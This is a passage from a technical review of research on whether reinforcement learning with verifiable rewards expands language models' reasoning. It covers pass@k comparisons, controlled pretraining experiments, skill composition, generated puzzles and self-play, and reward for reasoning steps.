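After 150 updates, pass@1 had more than doubled, while pass@256 had fallen by only 0.8 points, or about seven problems. On MATH-500, the trained model was slightly ahead of the base model even at 256 attempts. Five other RL algorithms gave similar results, and three of them slightly beat the base model's pass@256 on the 821 problems. The paper's statement that base models consistently do better at large $k$ is too strong, because the two are roughly level after moderate training. The later decline is harder to dismiss, since by 450 updates the model solved about 43 fewer of the 821 problems.

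Part of the decline may come from less varied output. Yue and colleagues raised the randomness of an RL-trained model's sampling until its outputs were about as varied as the base model's. This helped slightly, but the base model stayed ahead at large $k$.

### Lucky guesses at large k

At large $k$, guessing raises a base model's pass@$k$ more than its RL-trained version's if the base model's answers vary more. Suppose neither model can solve a certain problem. The base model guesses evenly among 200 plausible numbers, one of which is right, so its pass@256 is $1 - 0.995^{256}$, or about 72%. The RL-trained model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time and otherwise guesses like the base model, so its pass@256 is about 6%. The base model would appear far more capable.

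Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL-trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after they removed problems that seemed easy to guess, the base model had a sound solution to 5 of 6 (leaving out one ambiguous case), and the RL-trained model to 4 of 6. The samples are small, but guessing doesn't seem to favour the base model much.

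The standard for "sound" was also fairly lenient. In one of the two base-model solutions that the paper prints as correct, the model has to find how many of 900 residents own all of four given items. It sets up a valid equation but then writes 1924 − 805 instead of 2024 − 905. Both numbers are too small by 100, so the errors happen to cancel and the answer, 73, is right.

The programming tasks are a better check because a model is unlikely to solve them by guessing. In a run of 51 problems from LiveCodeBench, the starting model solved 23 and its RL-trained version solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed. This fits the mathematics results, though a difference of three problems is small.

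Even when no correct answers come from guessing, pass@k doesn't show a sharp limit on what a model can do. A language model gives every token some probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write any solution (unless the sampling settings discard unlikely tokens, as Yue and colleagues' did). A pass@256 of 50% corresponds to a success rate of about 0.27% per attempt. If RL raises the success rate on a problem from 0.02% to 2%, pass@256 rises from about 5% to 99%, and the problem seems to change from unsolvable to solvable. Pass@k is therefore best understood as a test of whether correct solutions are common enough to turn up in $k$ attempts. How common they need to be depends on the use. A correct solution that appears once in 400 attempts is valuable only if someone, or a program, can recognise it.

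### Longer training and more attempts

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that standard RLVR stays within the base model's limits because the model fails every attempt at the problems that most require new reasoning, and so learns nothing from them. Sampling more attempts can help. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 attempts has a 1.6% chance of including a success, and a group of 512 has a 40% chance.

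The best-known evidence against a fixed limit is *ProRL* (2025), whose subtitle states that prolonged RL expands reasoning boundaries. According to *Aryabhata 2* (2026), it showed that performance can keep improving over thousands of updates. But *BroRL* (2025) found that the 1.5-billion-parameter ProRL model, trained with 16 attempts per problem, stopped improving after about 3,000 updates and then got worse. It improved again when training continued from that point with 512 attempts per problem, so the plateau was partly a result of the training settings. Higher benchmark scores do not settle the dispute, however, because greater reliability also raises them.

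*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tests the point more directly. It selects problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts and tests them again during training. Some became solvable, but as training continued, the model became unable to solve a growing number of other problems that it had been able to solve. Chance can account for part of the gain. A problem with a 0.1% success rate per attempt has a 77% chance of remaining unsolved after 256 attempts, and then a 23% chance of being solved in the next 256 without any training. A fair comparison needs a second set of attempts from the base model.

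### A controlled test of both views

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled everything their models had seen by training them from scratch on generated word problems. The models had 100 million parameters. To make each problem, a program turns a network of quantities that depend on one another into a story about, for example, animals in zoos or teachers in schools. The number of arithmetic operations sets the difficulty. An answer counts as correct only if all the intermediate steps are also right, which excludes most lucky guesses.

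Pretraining used 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. GRPO training then used 200,000 samples from one of four ranges: 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations.

| Test problems | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 2–10 operations | Solves nearly all within 128 attempts | Higher pass@1, no gain in pass@128 from any range |
| 11–14 operations | Solves some within 128 attempts | Higher pass@128 after training on 11–14 |
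| 15–20 operations | Solves almost none | Higher pass@128 after training on 11–14 |

The largest gain in pass@128 was 42 points. There was no gain when pretraining had already covered the RL problems, or when they were so hard that the model almost never solved them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the two sides of the dispute have studied different tasks. Yue and colleagues used standard mathematics and programming benchmarks, which resemble much of the pretraining data, while *ProRL* and similar work reported large gains on synthetic tasks with little pretraining coverage. Zhang and colleagues recommend training on problems that a model fails at first but solves within several attempts, and selecting new ones as it improves.

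RL could produce this pattern without teaching any new operation. For example, it might raise the accuracy of each step from 70% to 90%, with errors independent across steps.

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps, pass@1 | 10 steps, pass@128 | 18 steps, pass@1 | 18 steps, pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.8% | 97% | 0.16% | 19% |
| 90% | 35% | 100% | 15% | 100% |

On ten-step problems, pass@128 hardly changes and RL seems only to have made the model more reliable, but on 18-step problems the same improvement looks like a new ability. Each description is fair for problems of that length. The calculation is only an illustration, but it shows that a large gain in pass@128 is not by itself evidence that the model has learned a new method.

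### Prior exposure, mid-training and process rewards

Zhang and colleagues also tested how much a model must see in pretraining before RL can help. Pretraining included problems with up to 20 operations in one type of story, but any problems in a second type had only two. RL then covered both types at every difficulty. The model did not learn to solve harder problems of the second type when that type made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data. At 1%, it learned to solve even those with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points.

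The 1% threshold may not carry over to larger models. In this experiment, 1% is roughly 100 million tokens, and it is unclear whether a corpus a thousand times larger would still need 1% or only the same number of tokens. The model had also practised long problems in the first type of story, so it only had to connect new vocabulary to a procedure it already knew.

Next, the researchers split a fixed compute budget between mid-training and RL, both on problems with 11 to 14 operations. They converted the cost of RL into training tokens with

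$$T_{\text{RL}} \approx \tfrac{5}{3}\,N r L,$$

where $N$ is the number of RL samples, $r$ the number of attempts at each and $L$ the length of an attempt in tokens. With six attempts of 2,048 tokens, one problem costs as much as 20,480 tokens of mid-training. Spending 20% of the budget on RL gave the best pass@1 on problems with 11 to 14 operations, while spending 80% on RL was better for those with 15 to 20. On these hardest problems, the combination beat RL alone by 10.8%. Mid-training probably helps because it shows the model correct solutions at a difficulty where it would rarely find them by itself, and RL can then reinforce them.

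In a last experiment, they rewarded the steps as well as the answer:

$$R = \alpha R_{\text{answer}} + (1-\alpha) R_{\text{steps}}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$, a correct answer with half of its steps right earns 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 instead of 1. Process rewards raised pass@1 on problems with 15 to 20 operations by 4–5%. A stricter rule that gave no reward unless every step was right also helped. The comparison somewhat favours process rewards because the test required correct steps, which training on final answers alone did not directly reward.

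These results explain the dispute better than those of any other single study, but the models are tiny and were trained only on this kind of problem. Nobody knows exactly what a real base model's pretraining covered, so a developer has to estimate the useful range of difficulty by sampling the model's attempts.

### Choosing between known strategies

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) studied what changes during a successful RL run. They used Qwen2.5-1.5B and arithmetic modulo 11, in which numbers start again from 0 after 10, so 5 + 8 = 2. They replaced the numbers with random symbols so that the model could rely less on arithmetic it already knew.

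Some problems give a starting number and ask for the result. In arithmetic modulo 11, starting at 5 and applying the steps "add 8, multiply by 4" gives 8, because 5 + 8 = 2 and 2 × 4 = 8. Inversion problems give the result and ask for the starting number. Forward reasoning applies the steps in order, which is easy when the start is known. Solving an inversion problem this way requires carrying an unknown through the steps and solving $4x + 10 = 8$ at the end. Backward reasoning undoes the steps from the result, so 8 ÷ 4 = 2 and 2 − 8 = 5. This is easy for inversion problems but awkward for problems that give the start.

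The researchers first used SFT to teach models one of two strategies or a random mixture of both, on problems with two to five steps. They then applied GRPO on problems of either the same length or six to nine steps. All scores below are for problems with six to nine steps.

| Strategy taught | Problem type | After SFT | After RL on 2–5 steps | After RL on 6–9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | Find the result | 97.1% | 91.7% | 99.3% |
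| Forward | Find the start | 10.7% | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Backward | Find the result | 11.9% | 10.1% | 11.6% |
| Backward | Find the start | 38.9% | 25.6% | 96.0% |
| Both | Find the result | 64.3% | 91.5% | 97.1% |
| Both | Find the start | 27.1% | 32.2% | 94.1% |

After RL on the longer problems, the models that knew both strategies got at least 95% right overall. The forward-only and backward-only models levelled off at about 60% and 50%. None of these models discovered the other strategy, and on the type of problem that did not suit their own, they stayed at about 11%, close to the 9% expected from guessing among eleven symbols.

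RL improved the models in two ways. It taught models that had both strategies to match the strategy to the problem, which took only about 40 updates. It also made a strategy more accurate on longer problems, but this took more updates and happened only when the RL problems were longer than those in SFT. The accuracy of backward reasoning on inversion problems rose from 38.9% to 96.0% after RL on harder problems, but fell to 25.6% after RL on easy ones. The per-step calculation above shows how this kind of improvement could help a model solve a wider range of problems.

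The share of solutions using each strategy also followed the mix of training problems. When 90% of the problems asked for the result, about 90% of the solutions used forward reasoning. Krishnamurthy and colleagues suggest that backtracking may have increased in models such as DeepSeek-R1 for a similar reason, with RL training the model to use an existing behaviour where it helps.

The experiment does not rule out RL producing a new strategy. The runs lasted at most 1,000 updates, far fewer than in *ProRL*. About one guess in eleven also earned a reward, which may have weakened the signal favouring any better method. Still, a model that had practised only one approach gained nothing from RL on half of the problems, which is a strong argument for including varied solution methods in the earlier training.

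Studies of ordinary mathematics models suggest something similar. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) had Qwen3-4B-Base write solutions, but used the RL-trained model's top choice of token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This changed about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain from RL. Sharpening the base model, which makes it favour its own likely solutions more strongly, did not consistently recover the gain on AIME, so RL supplies some choices that sharpening does not. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RL changes a model's output probabilities but leaves its internal representation of arithmetic errors largely unchanged.

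*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The base model solved each of them within 64 attempts, but it succeeded on 23.5% of single attempts, so these problems were not near the limit of its abilities. The paper also finds that short RL runs mostly improve formatting, while longer runs modestly improve reasoning as well.

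### Models that search for information

RL might matter more when a model can act on what it finds. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, gave Qwen2.5-7B a search tool and measured pass@(k,T), the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds when each may use up to $T$ rounds of search. A model may need two searches to find the nationality of a film's director, one to identify the director and another to look up their nationality. If each attempt allows only one search, extra attempts cannot replace the second search.

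One copy of the model was trained with GRPO and another with SFT on expert search records, both using the same 200 questions. The table shows how many of 100 problems each model solved at least once in 64 attempts, with up to five searches per attempt.

| Test problems | Base | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Two searches, the second depending on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

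Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL expands what the model can do, specifically on questions that require sequential searches. The table does not support the claim that the gain is specific to sequential searches, because RL also produced a net gain of four problems on independent searches. In both cases the model gained five problems and lost one. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur 22% of the time. The mathematics row gives an idea of the noise, since SFT appears to have added five problems there even though neither model was trained on mathematics. A checkpoint of the RL model from 150 updates before the end of training solved 78 of the sequential questions, only one more than the base model.

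The difference between RL and SFT is more convincing. On sequential questions, RL solved nine that SFT missed, and SFT solved one that RL missed, a split that would occur by chance about 2% of the time. SFT made the model's searches much less varied. In 64 attempts at a question, the SFT model averaged 14.7 different sequences of searches, compared with 40.1 for the base model and 45.5 for the RL model.

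The RL model scored slightly lower than the base model on single attempts at sequential questions (33.5% compared with 36.3%) and overtook it only with about four or more attempts. Yue and colleagues found the reverse. The difference may reflect a real distinction between searching and mathematics, or only that a small training run had not made the model more reliable. Zhai and colleagues explain the gain as a shift of probability towards strategies the base model already had, which is close to how Yue and colleagues describe RL on mathematics.

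### Generalisation bounds

Accuracy on a test set is only an estimate of how a model will do on new problems. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derive a guaranteed minimum instead. Their argument is that a change to a model cannot store many answers if a few bits are enough to describe it. Let $m$ be the number of training problems, $n$ the number of attempts at each, and $C$ the number of bits needed to describe the change from the base model. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

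$$\text{true accuracy} \ \ge\ \text{training accuracy} - \left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right)\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2 + 2\ln C + \ln(2/\delta)}{2m}},$$

where true accuracy is the average over all the problems that the source of the training data could produce.

An ordinary RL update takes too many bits for this to be useful. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained a teacher with RL and used on-policy distillation to pass its behaviour to a compact student. The student's update is 3,984 numbers, each rounded to one of five values. For mathematics, the update takes 7,726 bits for a training set of 456,285 problems, or less than 0.02 bits per problem, which is far too few to store the answers. With 64 attempts per problem and $\delta = 0.05$, the penalty in the formula is about 8.6 points. Estimating training accuracy from a sample of 4,096 problems adds roughly another 2 points.

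The method was applied to Qwen3.5-4B in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The students kept 84–97% of their teachers' accuracy. The guaranteed accuracy was 6–11% below the students' actual accuracy and 9–51% above the base model's.

The guarantee rules out memorisation of the training answers during RL as the source of the students' gains. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the base model has also acquired new capabilities, but this does not follow. The bound concerns average accuracy, which can rise because a model becomes more reliable or learns the required answer format. The proof also assumes that the base model is independent of the sampled problems. If pretraining had already included many of them, as happened with Qwen2.5 and MATH-500, the update could draw on answers stored in the base model, and the guarantee might not hold.

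More importantly, the guarantee applies only to problems from the same source as the training data. A model that had learned to add without carrying would still get a high guaranteed accuracy if none of the training sums needed a carry. To get a guarantee for a different kind of problem, Zhu and colleagues need a new set of those problems with known answers, and the bound is then effectively an ordinary test score with a margin of error. They tried all twelve combinations of training on one subject and testing on another, and in nine the guaranteed accuracy was above the base model's. The largest improvement was 25.9 points, on general knowledge after training on mathematics. After training on database queries, the guaranteed accuracy in mathematics was 4 points below the base model's.

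## Composed problems, puzzles and games as training tasks

In most experiments, a model trained with RL learns to combine skills only if it practises them together rather than one at a time. Practising combinations usually improves the single skills as well. Programs and games can generate unlimited problems of this kind, but there is less evidence that training on them helps with other subjects.

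### Nesting functions that a model already knows

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 25 functions that change a string of letters. For example, one function deletes repeated neighbouring letters, turning "tiheass" into "tiheas", and another deletes vowels, turning "tiheas" into "ths". Each function had a meaningless name such as func_16, so the model could not guess what it did or remember it from pretraining.

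In the first stage, the researchers gave the model each function's definition and had it work out answers. They kept the correct ones, removed the definitions from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on these examples, so that it had to learn what each name meant. In the second stage, they applied RL to problems that included only the names, with a reward for the correct final string. They trained one copy on single functions and another on nested pairs. The tests used functions absent from the RL problems.

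RL on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90%, but accuracy on three or more nested functions stayed near zero. RL on nested pairs raised accuracy on three nested functions from 5% to about 30%, and on four from 1% to 15%. Rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model on its own correct solutions, reached only 15% on new pairs after training on the same pairs, compared with 64% for RL, and never exceeded 2.6% on three functions.

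The model was still less accurate on longer nestings. If its errors were independent, 64% accuracy on pairs would imply 80% per function and 51% on three functions, but its accuracy on three was 27%. Some of the functions lengthen the string, which may make later steps harder.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that RL taught a new skill. With five nested functions, RL's advantage grew from 4 points on a single attempt to about 25 points with 1,024 attempts, whereas Yue and colleagues had found that its advantage on mathematics benchmarks disappeared as attempts increased. But Llama had surely seen nested functions in ordinary code, and the first stage then fine-tuned it on about 116,000 answers that each used one function, which may have taught it to stop after one. Before RL, it ignored the nesting altogether in more than half of its answers to three-function problems, and after RL on pairs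 of functions it never did. RL may therefore have partly restored an ability that the fine-tuning had suppressed.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoid this doubt by pretraining their own model on simple chains of symbol-rewriting steps, so they know everything in its pretraining data. After RL with a reward for the final answer, the model could solve new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even when given far more attempts. Rejection fine-tuning helped early on, but its gains then levelled off.

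The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which given numbers must be combined to reach a target. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the basics of both tasks, then applied RL only to the string problems. Accuracy on three-number Countdown puzzles rose from about 17% to 35% when the RL problems included combinations of two functions, but only to about 20% when they covered single functions. A model that had not learned the basics of Countdown failed completely. Practice at combining steps seems to transfer, provided the model already knows the steps of the new task.

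### Skills practised separately

Sun and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on pairs of skills from OMEGA, the set of generated mathematics problems, but never on problems that needed both skills. In one pairing, accuracy rose from 13% by nearly 70 points on rotating polygons, and from 6% to 22% on matching patterns of letters. In most pairings, accuracy on the combined problems rose little or not at all. For example, training on greatest common divisors and polynomial roots did not improve accuracy on problems that combined the two.

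Some of these failures are weak evidence about a model's ability to combine skills. If errors are independent, a model with 83% accuracy on one skill and 22% on the other would solve only about 18% of combined problems, even if it combined the skills perfectly. In the two most successful pairings, accuracy on the combined problems rose by 7.5 and 15 percentage points, and replacing either skill with a related one reduced the gain.

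Scores on problems that required a new strategy stayed near zero in most settings. The one notable gain, of 10 points, came from test problems simple enough for the old method to work.

Programming gave a different result. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write programs that simulate balls bouncing inside a container. Each training problem had one complication, such as gravity, a moving box or several balls. On problems with two complications, which the model had never practised together, its accuracy rose from near zero to 60–70%. The researchers, some of whom also worked on OMEGA, suggest that programs are easier to combine because the code for gravity and the code for a moving box can be merged as modules, whereas OMEGA's combined problems require a new line of reasoning. On programming problems that needed a different kind of insight,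 such as recognising a perfectly periodic path, accuracy stayed near zero, as it had in OMEGA.

### Composition as a dependency graph

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, give the most systematic account of what makes composition hard. They represent a problem as a graph in which each node is one use of a skill, and an arrow shows that one step needs the output of another. This gives three levels:

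1. A single-skill chain repeats one skill, such as inserting numbers into a list one after another.
2. A multi-skill chain switches between skills, such as inserting and deleting.
3. A branch-merge graph splits into parts that the model works on separately and then joins, so it has to retrieve results from much earlier in its working.

The first two levels use five common data structures, including arrays, search trees and heaps. In an array problem, the model might start with [1, 2, 3] and have to insert 4 at position 2, delete the item at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1. With positions counted from zero, the list becomes [1, 2, 4, 3], then [2, 4, 3], then [2, 5, 4, 3]. The third level uses segment trees, which repeatedly split a list in half, then combine summaries of the halves from the bottom up.

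At each level, He and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on single operations and another on sequences of operations, using 30 GRPO updates and a reward for the correct final answer. The training problems had lengths of 5 to 10, and the test problems had lengths of up to 30. Length is the size of the starting structure and, for sequences, also the number of operations.

Training on single operations often improved performance on them, but it helped only slightly with sequences that used one skill and hardly at all with sequences that used two. Training on sequences clearly improved performance on sequences and was about as good for single operations. The difference was largest for segment trees. Both copies of the model were nearly perfect on the separate operations, but the accuracy of the copy trained on those operations quickly fell to near zero when it had to build whole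 trees. Even the copy trained on whole trees got much worse as the trees grew.

Both copies had the same number of updates, but the one trained on sequences got more practice, because a ten-step problem contains ten operations. This might explain why training on sequences improved the single skills so much, but not why a model that had almost mastered the parts of a segment tree could not build one.

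He and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. Let $\varepsilon$ be the model's error rate on single operations, $q(c)$ the share of those operations that involve situation $c$, and $\mu_t(c)$ the share of composed problems that reach situation $c$ at step $t$ after no mistakes. Then

$$P(\text{failure}) \le \varepsilon\,\max_c \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(c)}{q(c)},$$

where $T$ is the number of steps. If a ten-step problem involves the same mix of situations as the single operations, the fraction is 10, and an error rate of 1% allows at most 10% failures. This is the familiar compounding of step errors. But if one situation is ten times as common in composed problems, the fraction is 100 and the bound rises to 100%, so it guarantees nothing. All of the model's rare errors could lie in exactly that situation. In a branch-merge graph, several operations can be ready at once, which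 never happens in single-operation practice, so even perfect accuracy on the parts gives no guarantee.

Transfer from composed problems to their component steps is easier to guarantee than the reverse. If a wrong first step always ruins the answer, a model that solves 95% of composed problems gets at least 95% of first steps right. This assumption is strict, since a model that checks its work can recover from a wrong first step.

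Transfer to unseen skills was modest. Practice with ordinary search trees gave small gains on kd-trees, which organise points in two dimensions and require a new splitting operation. Training directly on kd-trees helped much more. The model also improved only modestly when the same tasks appeared as stories about clinic appointments or space travel, but it kept its advantage when the trees and graphs had different shapes from those in training.

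A pilot study on tool use showed the same pattern. A model trained on 300 requests that each needed one function call did not generalise well to requests that needed several, while a model trained on 300 requests that needed several did well on both kinds.

### Which combinations a model learns first

Combinations with the same number of steps can differ greatly in difficulty. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models on Countdown puzzles with three or four numbers and sorted the solutions by structure. The table shows how often an answer was correct when its last operation was a division.

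| Structure | Example | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal parts | (9 + 3) ÷ (6 − 2) = 3 | 88% | 91% |
| Longer part first | (8 × 3 − 4) ÷ 5 = 4 | 77% | 83% |
| Longer part last | 6 ÷ (1 − 3 ÷ 4) = 24 | 61% | 80% |

Park and colleagues explain the last row as a problem of looking ahead. To write 6 ÷ (1 − 3 ÷ 4), the model has to write "6 ÷" before it works out the expression in parentheses, much as a model in the path-star task has to choose the first step before the rest of the path. With SFT, models learned the structures in a different order, so which structures are hardest depends on the training method as well as the puzzles.

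The researchers also removed the pattern A ÷ B + C and every four-number pattern built on it from training. The model still learned to use them. The base model could already write these patterns, but it rarely did so for puzzles where they worked, even with many more attempts. RL therefore seems to have taught the model when to use a pattern.

The models also solved some puzzles larger than those in training. They found a correct answer within 32 attempts for 68–75% of five-number puzzles and 41–45% of six-number ones.

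### Why the studies disagree

Differences in the training tasks explain much of the disagreement. OMEGA's combination test used models trained on separate skills, an approach that also failed in experiments by Yuan and colleagues and by He and colleagues. Yuan and colleagues succeeded when they trained models on pairs of skills. They make this point themselves, and propose that a model learns to combine skills only if it is rewarded for doing so.

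That cannot be the whole explanation, because the bouncing-ball programs combined skills without any such reward. The tasks also differ. The string task only requires the model to apply functions in the right order, which is not enough for OMEGA's combined problems. The bouncing-ball programs are closer to the string task, since they mostly require fitting known parts together.

In their finite-field experiments, Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that RL extended composition to problems with three to five parts only if the earlier SFT had included two-part examples. They acknowledge that this is in tension with the string results. One possible reason for the difference is that RL needs some successes to learn from. Yuan and colleagues' starting model already solved 5% of three-function problems, and presumably more of the pairs it practised, so a group of 16 attempts would often include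 a correct one.

Later studies use the string task with different starting points. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) adds problems in which two functions feed into a third, and finds that RL after SFT improves accuracy at various depths of nesting. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) starts from a model trained on all 441 ordered pairs of 21 functions. Because this model has already learned to compose functions, any success with longer chains cannot show that it discovered composition by itself.

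### Chaining existing problems

Developers can make composed tasks out of ordinary questions. In *Composition-RL*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) replace a number in one problem with a quantity that depends on the answer to another. For example, the first problem might ask for the total number of lamps, X, when a shop has 27 and orders 45 more. The second might ask how far a train travels in Y hours at 60 kilometres per hour, where Y = X − 69. The model has to find X = 72 and then Y = 3 before it can calculate the answer, 180 kilometres.

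Chaining makes easy problems hard enough to be useful for training again. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 12,000 competition problems, the model soon solved about 75% of them on every attempt. Such problems provide no training signal for GRPO, so only about 3,000 remained useful. Chaining can also turn the 12,000 problems into about 144 million ordered pairs.

Xu and colleagues trained models on chains of two and tested them on chains of three.

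| Model size | RL on original problems | RL on chains of two |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

A chain has the same final answer as its last problem, so a model that recognised that problem could recall the answer without solving the others. But only 0.43% of the attempts the researchers examined had the right final answer and a wrong intermediate value. This makes it unlikely that models often guessed or recalled the final answer without solving the earlier problems, though a model could still work out the intermediate value and then recall the final answer.

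Training on chains also improved scores on ordinary problems. For the 4-billion-parameter model, AIME 2024 accuracy was 23.3% after RL on the original problems and 30.5% after RL on chains of two. It reached 37.9% when training moved from single problems to chains of two and then three. The 37.9% figure also reflects extra training, because each stage continued from the previous one. Chains of three did not work better than chains of two when each was used alone.

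Two control experiments suggest that the dependence between the problems matters. With equal numbers of training problems, the average score on six benchmarks was 30.3% for chained problems, 28.0% when the prompt supplied the intermediate value, and 24.8% when the two problems simply appeared one after the other. RL on the original problems gave 28.1%. Chaining physics problems to mathematics problems also worked better than training on a mixture of the two subjects or on one subject and then the other.

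### Generated puzzles

A procedural environment is a program that creates problems and checks the answers. For He and colleagues' array problems, the program chooses a random list and a sequence of operations, then applies the operations to the list to find the answer. Ten starting numbers between 0 and 100 already allow about $10^{20}$ possible lists. The developer can make the problems harder by adding operations. Other environments check a proposed solution without computing one first. In Countdown, the program only has to evaluate the proposed expression and compare the result with the target.

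Reasoning Gym (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 100 such generators in areas including algebra, logic and graph theory. SynLogic (2025) has 35 kinds of logic task, again with adjustable difficulty. *ProRL*'s evidence that long RL runs expand a model's abilities came partly from Reasoning Gym puzzles.

An unlimited supply of problems may still lack variety. Park and colleagues found two biases in the usual Countdown generators, including the one in Reasoning Gym. First, a generator that picks expressions at random can produce A + B + C + D in 120 equivalent ways but A ÷ (B − C ÷ D) in only one. Second, it discards results that are not whole numbers from 1 to 99, which removes most multiplications and divisions. A model can therefore get a high average score mainly by adding and subtracting. Park and colleagues avoid this by choosing an expression's pattern first,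 then finding numbers that fit.

A generator whose tasks are new can also help rule out contamination. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun and colleagues invented a text language for Manufactoria, a 2010 game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the problems in one puzzle family within 128 attempts. After RL that first gave partial credit and later rewarded only complete solutions, it solved the whole family. The model can't have recalled these solutions from pretraining, because neither the language nor the puzzles existed then.

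The same experiments show that difficulty alone is a poor guide for choosing practice tasks. The target puzzles asked for factories that accept tape containing a certain sequence of colours. Preliminary practice on recognising other colour patterns led to almost complete success. Accuracy stayed low after practice on an equally difficult family of puzzles, in which the colours stood for the digits of binary numbers.

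### Models that set their own tasks or play games

In self-play, a model creates its own practice. Absolute Zero (2025) has a model propose small programming tasks and then solve them, while a code executor checks that the tasks are valid and the answers correct, as *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) summarises it. Some tasks give a program and an input and ask for the output. Others ask for a suitable input, or for a program that fits given examples. If the model solves a proposed task in a share $s$ of its attempts, the reward for proposing it is

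$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases}1-s & \text{if } 0 < s \le 1,\\ 0 & \text{if } s = 0.\end{cases}$$

A task the model solves in two of eight attempts earns 0.75, while one it always or never solves earns zero. This scoring rewards the model for proposing tasks that are hard but possible.

Absolute Zero used no mathematics problems for this training, but reported that average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks rose by 10.9 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 15.2 points for its coding version.

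SPIRAL (2025) has a model play two-player games against itself, with a reward for winning. The games are tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn poker, in which each player gets one card from a three-card deck. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average on mathematics benchmarks by 8.6 points, a larger gain than supervised fine-tuning on 25,000 records of expert play produced.

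Self-play tasks cannot leak benchmark questions, but the model may already have seen those questions in pretraining. Like the random rewards in the Qwen2.5 experiments, self-play might bring out memorised solutions or teach a base model to finish its answers properly. To show that the games matter, an experiment would need a control with random rewards and a test on new problems. Yuan and colleagues found a narrower gain, on Countdown, but it is easier to interpret because they used a Llama model and compared two kinds of RL on the same string functions.

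Recent work tries to make self-play more general. *STRATAGEM* (2026) argues that rewarding wins does not separate reasoning that transfers from tricks that work in only one game. It therefore gives extra weight to games in which the model reasons abstractly, and reports its strongest gains on competition mathematics. *GameSmith* (2026) adds variety by synthesising new games. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) argues that a model stops improving once it can learn nothing more from the tasks it creates.

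### Dense practice as a form of memorisation

A generator can cover one kind of task so thoroughly that every test problem closely resembles a training problem. For instance, Yuan and colleagues created 50,000 problems with two nested functions. Their 25 functions form only 625 ordered pairs, so each pair appears in at least 80 problems on average. A model could learn each pair as a separate function and do well on new strings without learning to combine functions. The same objection applies to dense sampling of ARC-AGI tasks.

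Their test rules this out by using deeper nesting and functions that never appeared in the RL problems. *Compositional Self-Improvement* guards against it differently, by putting all chains that contain the same functions, in any order, on the same side of the train-test split. By contrast, a high score on new problems from the training generator is still an in-distribution result, however many problems there are.

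This practice can teach a model a method that works only for one family of problems. That is not memorisation in the strict sense, because a model can't store answers to $10^{20}$ lists. For example, in OMEGA, RL on finding the rank of ordinary matrices raised accuracy on those problems by 56 points, but accuracy on matrix problems designed to need a different approach fell by 30 points from 70%.

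## Rewarding the steps and the strategy as well as the answer

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, so it can reinforce a bad method that happens to give the right answer. Suppose a model has to simplify 16/64 and cancels the two 6s. It gets 1/4, which is right, but the same method would turn 12/24 into 1/4 instead of 1/2. GRPO would reinforce the whole attempt, including the step that cancels the 6s. Developers can try to prevent this by scoring the steps or by choosing training problems on which only a good strategy succeeds.

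### Right answers from wrong steps

*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this fraction as one example of a wider problem. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base with an outcome reward, and four annotators then recorded 131 flaws in the reasoning behind its correct answers to competition problems. For example, the model checked a rule for a few values of $n$ and declared it true for every $n$, or divided by $x$ without ruling out $x = 0$. In 21 cases, which the paper calls miracle steps, the working stopped making sense and then the right result suddenly appeared.

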